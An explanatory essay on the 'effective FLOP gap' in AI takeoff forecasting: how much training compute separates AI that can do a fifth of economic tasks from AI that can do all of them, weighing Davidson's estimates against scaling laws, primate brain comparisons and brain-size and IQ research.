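# How much more training compute separates AI that can do a fifth of economic tasks from AI that can do all of them

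## What the gap measures

The effective FLOP gap, a measure some AI forecasters use, is the factor by which training computation must grow, after allowing for better methods, to get from AI that can do a fifth of the economy's mental work to AI that can do all of it. Davidson (2023) named the gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Davidson's best guess for the factor was about 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million considered plausible.

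Davidson estimated the gap to help work out how long AI will take to go from being good enough to matter enormously to the economy to being able to do all the mental work that people do. Forecasters call this period takeoff. Its length matters because it is how long governments have to react, and how long researchers have to study systems resembling the most dangerous ones before those arrive. Davidson split the question into a distance and a speed, and the gap is the distance, measured in training compute.

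### Effective compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The definition in the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assigning such a number. Training runs involve so many of these steps that people count them in powers of ten. Davidson put the largest run as of mid-2022 at about 3e24 FLOP, or 3 followed by 24 zeros. One factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so 10,000 times is four orders of magnitude. Multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude, and nearly all the arithmetic about the gap relies on this.

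Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it accounts for better methods as well as more FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a FLOP achieves with current methods compared with the methods of a base year, which for Davidson is 2020. If training a model of a given ability took 1e24 FLOP in 2020 and takes 1e23 today, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. A laboratory that trains its next model on 100 times as many chips, for the same number of weeks, with methods 10 times as efficient, has raised its effective compute 1,000 times. That is three orders of magnitude, two from the chips and one from the methods.

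This is a simplification, because a better method may help large training runs more than small ones, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In one set of experiments the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16, so no single multiplier describes the improvement. Davidson's definition still works, because it assumes 2020 methods at both ends of the gap. But if new methods help most at the largest scales, the two ends will be closer together in physical FLOP than in effective compute.

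### Tasks, and what it takes to perform them

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of work that the brain does or that a person could do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. For a plumber, looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, picking a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next are all cognitive tasks, and only the physical execution is not.

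"Twenty percent of tasks" needs some way of weighing one task against another. Davidson's longer text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, uses money:

weight of a task = dollars people earned while doing it ÷ dollars people earned in total

Both figures are for 2020. Someone on $40 an hour who spent 500 hours that year answering email adds $20,000 to the weight of that task. Fixing the year keeps the weights from changing as automation makes some work cheaper and other work more expensive. But it also gives jobs invented after 2020 no weight. Davidson concedes that the percentage is hard to measure in practice.

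AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around it, and could finish those changes in under a year if they made them a priority. They don't have to actually make the changes, so the work of loan officers still counts if a bank keeps them purely out of caution. It doesn't count if the bank would first have to spend five years rebuilding its records.

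There is a further distinction between performing tasks and automating them. Imagine AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks, in a world with only enough chips to run one copy. It would replace almost nobody. To automate the writing of email, AI has to turn out at least as many emails as people do now, which takes enough running copies as well as enough ability. The gap concerns ability only. Davidson reports takeoff times in terms of automation, but on the report's central assumptions the world could run something like 10 trillion copies by the time it had trained AI able to perform every task, so the shortage of copies seldom binds. (Davidson also sets aside what each task costs to run, on the ground that computation equal to a human brain's already rented for roughly $10 an hour, while allowing that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive.)

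Davidson calls the 20 percent startpoint fairly arbitrary, but gives reasons against a much lower or higher one. At 5 percent, a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to reach the threshold without being much evidence about AI in general. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the world, and the period of interest would be partly over. Twenty percent is also easy to picture as a sum of money. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson guessed from market valuations that the AI of the time could automate less than 1 percent. A startpoint of 5 percent would make the gap wider and 50 percent would make it narrower, even though the facts about AI would be the same.

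### The gap as a difference between tasks

Let C(x) be the training requirement for x percent: the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform x percent of cognitive tasks. The AI may be one system or a collection of narrower ones. Then

gap = log₁₀ C(100%) − log₁₀ C(20%)

Davidson's central estimate is that, with 2020 methods, it would take 1e32 FLOP to train AI that can do a fifth of economic tasks and 1e36 FLOP to train AI that can do all of them. The gap is therefore 4 orders of magnitude, with a plausible range from about 1 to about 8.

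The figure of 1e36 describes a hypothetical in which experts in 2020 are given that much computation, and perhaps two to five years to experiment with it, and can then train AI that performs every task. This assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough. If some tasks require an idea that nobody had in 2020, and no amount of computation could have replaced it, then C(100%) and the gap are undefined. Davidson lists this assumption among the framework's limitations.

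The formula uses only the difference between the startpoint and the endpoint. Central values of 1e28 and 1e32 would give the same gap of 4 orders of magnitude, even though both kinds of AI would then be far easier to build. A wide gap also doesn't mean that full automation is far off. If the endpoint stays at 1e36, a wider gap means a lower startpoint, which training runs will reach sooner.

Davidson explained the gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec described human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Improving computers are like water slowly flooding this landscape. Moravec attributed the differences in height to people being strong at whatever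 long mattered for survival and weak at things far removed from it, while the potential of computers extends evenly over all tasks.

Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The gap is how much effective compute must increase to get from AI that can do a fifth of tasks, by that weighting, to AI that can do all of them.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the economy consisted of five tasks with equal weight, which AI could perform at these levels of effective compute:

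| Task | Training requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 1e27 |
| Translation | 1e29 |
| Programming | 1e30 |
| Legal advice | 1e31 |
| Running a company | 1e34 |

The water covers 20 percent of the land at 1e27 and everything at 1e34, so the gap is 7. Translation, programming and legal advice could sit anywhere in between and the gap would still be 7. If running a company took 1e38, the gap would be 11, even though four-fifths of the economy had not changed in the slightest. (Davidson's endpoint is "about" 100 percent, which leaves a little room to ignore a stubborn last sliver.)

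The gap is different from the amount of extra compute that takes AI from beginner to expert at a single task. If that took only half an order of magnitude in translation, and in each of the other four tasks, the gap would still be 7 orders of magnitude, because bookkeeping and running a company require such different amounts of compute. The requirements are spread out because AI has a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that it is much better relative to people at those tasks than at others. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies seven-digit numbers that hardly anyone can multiply in their head, but it can't do anything else. Measuring how fast AI moves through the human range in one game or school subject may therefore well understate the gap, and a forecaster who uses such a measurement has to add something for the differences between tasks.

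### From model size to training compute

The gap is a ratio of training compute, but some of the evidence about it comes from differences in brain size, which can be compared with differences in the size of AI models. The usual conversion from model size to training compute comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), known as the Chinchilla study after the model it introduced.

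"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" examined how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text to get the best predictions of text. The study trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens (word fragments). It found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget increases.

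Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model ten times larger does ten times the arithmetic on each token, and under the Chinchilla finding it should also be trained on ten times as many tokens, so its training takes 10 × 10 = 100 times the compute. Under this squared scaling rule, each order of magnitude in model size requires two in training compute. In the Chinchilla study's projections, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.21e20 FLOP and one with 10 billion needs 1.23e22, a ratio of 102.

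Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways, and their results imply that a tenfold larger model needs between 100 and about 150 times the compute. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other teams have also found that data and model size should grow at roughly the same rate. The field's previous rule, from 2020, put most of any extra compute into model size, so a tenfold larger model needed only about 23 times the compute. In 2021, someone converting a tenfold difference in brain size into training compute would have got about 1.4 orders of magnitude, where the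 squared rule gives 2.

The rule describes how to train a model to a given quality with the least compute, and developers often depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more tokens than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Nobody has checked whether the rule's exponent holds as far out as Davidson's endpoint, which is 12 orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs behind the rule, Chinchilla and Gopher, which used about 6e23 FLOP.

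### From the gap to years

With the gap in hand, the time to cross it is a division:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Effective compute grows through more spending on the largest training run, more FLOP per dollar from better chips, and more efficient algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, these growth rates add. Leaving out any help from AI itself, Davidson estimated a total of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to about 0.4 once a single run could no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips, and averaging about 0.5. At that average, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 8 years to cross, a gap of 1 takes 2 years, and a gap of 8 takes 16. The crossing time therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Davidson describes as very uncertain. AI that takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms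 shortens the crossing, to about 5 years in Davidson's best-guess simulation.

The speed is also uncertain, and the 0.5 now looks low. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the preceding decade at about 1 order of magnitude a year, including 0.4 from algorithms. For the report, Davidson deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, or about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that algorithmic efficiency, counting better data, has been rising about tenfold (1 order of magnitude) a year, with a credible range of 2 to 50 times. At that pace, better methods alone would still take 4 years to close a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

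## The difference between chimpanzee and human brains

One way to estimate the compute gap is to compare chimpanzee and human brains. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, have brains about a third as large, and can do very little of the work people are paid to do. If AI gains ability with size roughly as primates did, the difference between chimpanzee and human brains is a guide to the size of the gap.

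### The chimpanzee and rat calculations

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, as a measure of how much arithmetic a brain does per second. Humans have about 3 times as many synapses as chimpanzees. Davidson allows perhaps another factor of 3 for better "software", meaning that human brains may also get more out of each synapse. The two factors multiply to 9, which Davidson rounds to 10.

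There are two ways to turn this into training compute. If the brain is like an AI model, the squared scaling rule applies, and the factor of 10 becomes 100, or 2 orders of magnitude. Alternatively, one can add up the computation a brain does over a lifetime of learning. Chimpanzees and humans learn for about the same length of time, so on this method the factor of 10 stays a factor of 10, or 1 order of magnitude. Davidson's range is therefore 1 to 2. Without the rounding, and with the software factor separated out, the results in orders of magnitude are:

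| | Brain size, squared | A lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses only (3 times) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Synapses and software (9 times) | 1.9 | 1.0 |

So half of each total in the bottom row comes from the software factor, which is a guess. It's also not obvious that this factor should be squared. If better software makes a brain work like one with 3 times the synapses, squaring is right, because a developer using the old software would need a model 3 times larger and proportionally more data. If it only makes learning 3 times as efficient, the factor should count once, and the total is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

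Davidson runs the same calculation for rats. A rat's brain has about 100 times fewer synapses than a human's, and differences in software might widen the gap to 1,000 times. Squaring 1,000 gives 6 orders of magnitude. The lifetime method gives 4.5, with 3 from the brain and 1.5 from a childhood about 30 times longer. Davidson summarises the range as roughly 4 to 6 orders of magnitude.

Davidson finds the chimpanzee version more plausible but doesn't say why. Presumably it's because the rat version assumes that rats could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. Davidson calls this "not crazy", but it's a strong assumption. The two versions also can't both be right, because if rats selected this way could do 20 percent of the tasks, chimpanzees selected the same way could surely do much more, and would be the wrong animal to measure from.

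### Counting the cells

Counts of neurons (nerve cells) support the factor of 3 between chimpanzee and human brains. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The human total is 3.1 times the chimpanzee's.

The calculation also assumes that the extra neurons are of the same kind, since it treats a human brain as a bigger version of a chimpanzee's. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reviews counts made by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cells in samples. Among primates other than humans, a brain with 10 times the neurons is about 11 times as heavy. By that rule, a primate brain of human weight should have 93 billion neurons, which is close to the actual figure. The human cortex, the folded outer layer,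 holds 19 percent of the brain's neurons, a similar share to several other primates.

The human neuron count is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. This hardly affects the calculation, because with 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee, the ratio is between 2.2 and 3.5, or 0.7 to 1.1 orders of magnitude after squaring. Counting only cortical neurons makes more difference. Humans have roughly twice as many of these as other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, which gives 0.6 orders of magnitude after squaring.

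Davidson used synapses, though, and larger primate brains have more synapses per neuron. *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* (Sherwood, Miller and colleagues, 2020) found that synapse density in the cortex is fairly constant across primates, while neuron density is lower in larger brains. Humans had the most synapses per neuron, about as many as expected for their brain size. This supports using brain volume as a rough measure of synapse count, which brings the ratio back to about 3.

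The rat comparison is much less reliable, because rodent brains scale differently from primate brains. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a rodent brain with 10 times the neurons is 35 times as heavy, and a rodent brain of human weight would have only 12 billion neurons. It is also unclear whether human neurons have more or fewer synapses than rodent neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives estimates that one type of human cortical neuron has three to four times as many synapses as its mouse counterpart, but UChicago News reported a study of the visual cortex in which primate neurons had fewer than mouse neurons. A threefold error in synapses per neuron would change the squared result by about a factor of 10.

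Outside the primates, neuron counts can be a very poor guide to ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and the authors suggest that this may reflect specialised senses and movement.

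Even among primates, equal proportional increases in neurons needn't bring equal gains in ability. Herculano-Houzel points out that gorillas have about 3 times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about 3 times as many as gorillas. Davidson's method treats these two increases as equal, yet only the second led to an economy. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, perhaps with thresholds. If so, a factor of 3 can matter enormously at one point on the scale and very little at another, and no one knows where the corresponding points are for AI.

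### Whether bigger brains learn from more data

Unlike the lifetime method, the squared rule assumes that data grows in proportion to size. Does this hold in nature?

An unnamed reviewer of Davidson's draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought there was surprisingly good evidence that it does, at least across species. The reviewer compared the number of neurons in the cortex with the age at which young animals reach a certain stage of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight:

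| Species | Cortical neurons | Age at this stage | Weeks per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Monkey | 500 million to 3 billion | 1–2 months | 6 |
| Great apes other than humans | 7.5–9 billion | 5 months | 2.5 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months | 2 |

The cell counts look about right. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports 623 million for a golden retriever and the same 16.3 billion for humans.

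The reviewer read the table as showing a roughly constant 2 weeks of development per billion neurons. That fits the apes and humans, but the ratio for cats is four times as high, so development time grows more slowly than the neuron count. From cat to human, neurons increase 65-fold and development time only about 17-fold, so development time grows roughly as the 0.7 power of neurons. The step from great ape to human gives about the same exponent. If data grows the same way, training compute grows as the 1.7 power of brain size instead of the square. This lowers the estimate for Davidson's 9-fold difference only slightly, from 1.9 orders of magnitude to 1.6.

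A bigger problem is that time to a milestone may not measure data at all. Among these animals, those with bigger brains reach the same ability later, whereas larger language models generally reach a given accuracy after less text. The reviewer suggests that big-brained species learn slowly so that they can draw on more experience. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* describes how primates reach full brain size, walk, and have periods of heightened learning later than rodents do. But it also found that the synapses themselves develop on the same schedule in both.

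Davidson's lifetime method assumes that humans spend no more time learning than chimpanzees, but in the table humans take 1.6 times as long as other great apes to reach one stage in infancy. The true figure may well lie between the two methods' estimates. Davidson adds that AI could gain more from scale than primates did, because developers can increase the data along with the model, but that it could also gain less, because brains may have a better way of learning.

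### Whether a chimpanzee could do a fifth of the work

Even if the distance from chimpanzee to human is 1 to 2 orders of magnitude, it equals the gap only if a chimpanzee-sized mind could do exactly 20 percent of tasks. If it could do less, the 20 percent startpoint lies somewhere between chimpanzee and human, and the gap is smaller. If it could do more, the startpoint lies below the chimpanzee, and the gap is larger.

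The relevant comparison is with an imaginary animal that has as much brain as a chimpanzee but evolved to be useful to employers, since real chimpanzees did not evolve to do jobs. Most office work seems well beyond such an animal. But Davidson's definition of a cognitive task also includes the perception and moment-to-moment decisions in manual jobs, and chimpanzees are good at seeing, gripping and finding their way around. Warehouse picking, cleaning and harvesting all involve a lot of this. It is hard to say whether such tasks accounted for a fifth of what people earned in 2020, particularly because few of those jobs consist entirely of them.

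The closest evidence to a breeding test of this thought experiment comes from fish. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) counted neurons in guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. The lines differed by more than 15 percent in relative brain mass, and their neuron counts differed correspondingly. So selection can change a brain quickly, but here it did so by changing the brain's size, which the thought experiment has to hold fixed. The reviewer called this whole line of evidence "very ungrounded" because it relies on guessing what chimpanzee-like or mouse-like brains could do in the right conditions, and that seems fair.

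### Language, culture and what evolution selected for

Humans also learn from language, schooling, and centuries of other people's work, which chimpanzees lack. Someone who gives legal advice relies on all three. A child who grew up without them would have a human-sized brain but could do almost no paid mental work. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis in psychology, this explains most of the difference between human and chimpanzee abilities. On this view, chimpanzees are close to human infants in working memory and in their grasp of simple physical situations, and fall far behind mainly in learning from others.

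If that's right, much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from culture, but the chimpanzee calculation attributes it to a threefold difference in brain size. AI developers can train even a small model on the written record, without waiting for culture to accumulate. A chimpanzee-sized AI would then be far more useful than a chimpanzee, so the startpoint would come earlier and the gap would be wider than the calculation suggests.

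*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a related argument about evolution. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Evolution also doesn't look ahead. Passing knowledge to later generations is very valuable to a group, but the individual who does it gains little. Christiano argues more generally that selection steadily improves whatever it selects for, while everything else can change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness, so usefulness should improve more smoothly than it did between chimpanzees and humans.

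Christiano's argument about how sudden progress will be also affects the gap, because it implies that AI could reach 20 percent of tasks with a smaller "brain" than the chimpanzee comparison suggests. If a "brain" a tenth the size of a chimpanzee's were enough, the squared rule would add 2 orders of magnitude to Davidson's figure.

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, was only partly persuaded. Ngo agrees that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills and seriously lack cultural ones, but sees three possible explanations. Ngo gave 45 percent to Christiano's, that evolution wasn't directly selecting for advanced cultural skills. Another 40 percent went to the idea that such skills aren't much use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human, and 15 percent to the idea that they are too complex for such a species to acquire. (Ngo describes these as very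 rough.)

A simple calculation supports the 40 percent option. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) links in the chain. At 90 percent accuracy that is 10 links, and at 95 percent it is 20. A modest improvement in copying can therefore double how long knowledge lasts, and the gain from each further improvement grows as copying gets closer to perfect. If AI had to pass a similar threshold before it could use human culture, a small increase in size might take it from nearly useless to nearly human, and the gap in training compute could be as narrow as the chimpanzee calculation suggests. But language models much weaker than people already get a great deal out of human writing, which chimpanzees can't read, so the comparison is rather strained.

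Ngo also doubts that developers will do much better than evolution at spotting simple improvements, and gave only a 30 percent chance that they would continually pursue all the simple and powerful ones. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers also depend on automatic training processes, which may reward whatever is easiest to measure and miss some of what makes AI useful. In the comments under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah objected that evolution wasn't selecting for culture at all, whereas developers do check whether their systems are useful. The two also disagreed about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human history, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

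Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, draws a different lesson from the same history. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet they can also build nuclear power stations. Selection can't have prepared them for each of the skills involved, so he concludes that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made a huge range of tasks possible at once. This is a real difficulty for the view that culture explains everything, since a brain has to be general enough to use the culture. But getting from handaxes to power stations also took a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that this is where the suddenness came from. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Humans advanced rapidly once they could pass on much of what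 they learned, and AI training has no comparable loss of knowledge left to fix.

### Why the result is a loose lower bound

Even if all of Davidson's biological numbers were right, there would be reason to expect a wider gap for AI. Primates all share much the same cognitive design. According to the reviewer, a scaled-up primate brain would therefore overtake humans at everything at roughly the same time, within a factor of about 2 in size. AI has a different design and different strengths, so it will probably become useful in many kinds of work well before it matches people in all of them.

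The reviewer pictures tasks on a chart. The horizontal axis is how capable a person has to be to do the task, and the vertical axis is how hard the task is for machines relative to people. Going from chimpanzee to human is a move along the horizontal axis only. AI has to move farther, because it must go from tasks that are easy in both respects to tasks that are hard in both. The reviewer therefore treats brain comparisons as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly an extremely loose one.

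The bound can fail, because the two kinds of difficulty can cancel out. Suppose legal research needs a human brain, 2 orders of magnitude beyond a chimpanzee's, but suits machines so well that AI needs 2 orders of magnitude less. Suppose also that tidying a cluttered kitchen needs only a chimpanzee's brain, but suits machines so badly that AI needs 1 order of magnitude more. Tidying the kitchen is then harder for AI than legal research, by 1 order of magnitude. Moravec's landscape, which puts chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, shows a good deal of this pattern. The gap is wider than the brain comparison suggests only if some paid work is both demanding for people and poorly suited to machines, which seems likely (running a company, say). The reviewer also notes that AI might become so strong in some areas that it makes up for its weaknesses in others, much as people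 make up for being slower than cheetahs.

Davidson agrees that both animal comparisons underestimate the gap because they leave out AI's comparative advantages. Davidson concludes from them that a gap of 1 order of magnitude is plausible, with a weak best guess of about 3, and gives this evidence a weight of 2 out of 5 relative to the other evidence.

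## Differences in ability between people

People differ greatly in the work they can do, and those with larger brains may tend to be somewhat more intelligent. Davidson's other estimate from biology uses the strength of that tendency to gauge how much bigger an AI model must be to get from the ability of someone who can do little paid mental work to that of someone who can do nearly all of it. This avoids guessing how much office work a chimpanzee could do, but it depends on a small effect that researchers have argued about for decades.

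### From brain volume to IQ to compute

Davidson's calculation, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, draws largely on reasoning by Christiano. It uses IQ, which psychologists scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. After a few hours with the research, Davidson concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. The rest is arithmetic:

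1. It takes about 24 increases of 10 percent to make a brain ten times larger, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 10.
2. At 4.5 points each, 24 increases add about 110 points.
3. If an AI model gains as much from a 10 percent increase in size as a person does, a model ten times larger also gains about 110 points.
4. Under the squared scaling rule, that model needs 100 times the training compute, or 2 orders of magnitude.

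A gain of 110 points is the distance from IQ 45 to IQ 155. Davidson's intuition is that AI at the lower level could do less than 20 percent of economic tasks and AI at the upper level about all of them, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. As a formula:

gap = 2 × (IQ points to cross ÷ points per 10 percent) × log₁₀ 1.1

Davidson also gives two ways to get a smaller estimate. One is to drop the squaring, as in the lifetime method for chimpanzees, because people with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. The other is to use an IQ range half as wide, from 70 to 125. Either change alone makes the gap 1 order of magnitude, and both together make it 0.5.

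The case for dropping the squaring is fairly strong. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought that species with bigger brains might well learn from more data, but knew of no evidence that this holds within a species and would halve the estimate. The squared version also counts the compute for training AI on ten times the data but leaves out any ability AI would gain from that data, since the 4.5 points are what people gain from a larger brain alone.

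Davidson takes the calculation to suggest a gap of about 1 order of magnitude. He raises this to a weak best guess of 2 to 3, without calculating the increase, because early AI will be much better at some tasks than at others. He gives this evidence a weight of 3 out of 5, slightly more than he gives the animal comparisons.

### Brain volume and test scores

How good is the figure of 4.5 points? Researchers usually report a correlation, r. In this case it means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score, on average, r standard deviations above the mean. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research puts one standard deviation of brain volume at about 12 percent, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). So

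points per 10 percent = r × 15 × (10 ÷ 12) = 12.5 × r

and Davidson's 4.5 points correspond to a correlation of 0.36.

That is near the top of the published range. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many combinations of reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them, most results were in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme were 0.10 and 0.37. Estimates have fallen as studies have grown. The first study to use brain scans, with 40 college students, found 0.51.

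*Brain volume and intelligence* (Gignac and Bates, 2017) argues for a correlation of about 0.40. Short or narrow tests are noisy measures of intelligence, and noise weakens the correlation. In the studies with the best tests, it was 0.39. This is a fair point, and it matters here because Davidson's calculation is about ability, not scores on a quick test. But those studies had only 565 participants in total.

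A much larger sample gives an estimate in between. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) analysed scans of 13,608 British adults who had taken a two-minute reasoning test. After allowing for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test score, or up to 0.25 after correcting for the unreliability of the test. An extra 100 cubic centimetres went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher. For a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, 10 percent more volume would then add about 3 IQ points, or about 4 with the same correction. Davidson's figure is a little high by this standard.

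These figures are correlations, but the calculation requires the causal effect of brain size on intelligence. Children in richer families, for example, might have larger brains because they are better fed and score higher on intelligence tests because they go to better schools. One way to deal with this is to compare siblings. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) did so in a sample of 1,022 people and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.18 after correcting for noise. In another sample of 2,698 people, the correlation with head circumference was 0.19.

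Genetic studies also suggest that brain size has some effect on test scores. If so, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise scores, but many variants that raise scores may do so without enlarging the brain. Lee and Morris (2025) describe this pattern in their review of the research. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume had effects on IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 linked to IQ had matching effects on brain volume. The pattern is weaker in larger studies, and Lee and Morris suspect that total volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, another genetic analysis, found signs that ability also affects brain structure.

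The table shows how each correlation would change Davidson's answer. The last two columns give the results of the widest and narrowest versions of the calculation, in orders of magnitude.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Points per 10 percent | IQ 45 to 155, squared | IQ 70 to 125, not squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest result in the 2022 meta-analysis | 1.3 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.18 | Siblings | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
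| 0.24 | Main result of the 2022 meta-analysis | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.36 | Implied by Davidson's 4.5 points | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | Gignac and Bates's preferred figure | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The gap is wider if brain size has a weaker effect on ability, because AI then needs a larger increase in size for the same gain. If a 10 percent larger brain adds only 2 points, crossing 110 points takes 55 such increases instead of 24, which makes the brain 189 times larger. Squaring 189 gives about 36,000, or roughly 4.5 orders of magnitude, more than twice Davidson's 2. An effect of 2 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.16, slightly below the sibling result.

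The sibling result seems the best one to use, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of size. It doubles Davidson's numbers, giving a range of about 1 to 4. (This assumes that brain size and IQ vary among siblings in about the same proportion as in the population. If the standard deviation of brain volume is nearer 10 percent than 12, as Nave and colleagues' figures suggest, the estimates of the gap fall by about a sixth.)

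Volume may also be a poor measure of a brain's computation. Davidson cites a study of 94 brains in which 85 percent more volume came with only 61 percent more neurons. If computation is proportional to the number of neurons, 10 percent more computation requires a 13 percent larger brain and adds 5.8 points instead of 4.5, which narrows the gap from 2.0 to 1.6. Greenblatt considers the possibility that the number of connections grows faster than volume because there are more neurons to connect to. That would widen the gap.

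### Extrapolating beyond human brains

Even a perfectly measured effect would apply only within the range of human brain sizes. The standard deviation is 12 percent and nearly everyone is within three standard deviations of the average, so the largest normal brains are about twice the size of the smallest. Davidson's calculation covers a factor of 10, which is about 20 standard deviations.

Nave and colleagues report that the relationship seems weaker, or absent, among people with extremely large or small brains. Medical conditions may explain some of this, but the calculation depends on extending the trend far beyond the human range.

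The shape of the trend also matters. Davidson assumes that each 10 percent increase in brain size adds the same number of IQ points, while Nave and colleagues fitted a straight line, in which each extra 100 cubic centimetres adds the same number. The two are nearly indistinguishable within the normal range but differ widely outside it. For example, if an average brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres has an IQ of 100, and an extra 150 cubic centimetres adds 4.5 points, the straight line puts an IQ of 155 at about 3,300 cubic centimetres and an IQ of 45 at about minus 330, which is impossible. Davidson's assumption puts them at about 4,700 and 470 cubic centimetres.

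But 470 cubic centimetres is roughly the size of a chimpanzee's brain. A person with an IQ of 45 can usually talk and can learn some practical work, and no chimpanzee can do either nearly as well. So either brain size has a different effect over that range, or much of the difference between the species isn't due to size.

Brain volume also accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in IQ between people, based on a correlation of 0.24. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, yet the difference in average intelligence is very small or zero, probably because other features of the brain compensate, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Someone with an IQ of 155 doesn't have a brain three times the normal size. The calculation estimates how much brain size alone would have to increase to produce an effect that, in people, comes mainly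 from other things, and no one has observed a human brain that could confirm the answer.

### Skill at Go

Another approach is to measure how much extra compute takes AI from a weak human level to the best human level at a task, without considering brains. The board game Go is convenient because its players have Elo ratings, which predict who will win. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

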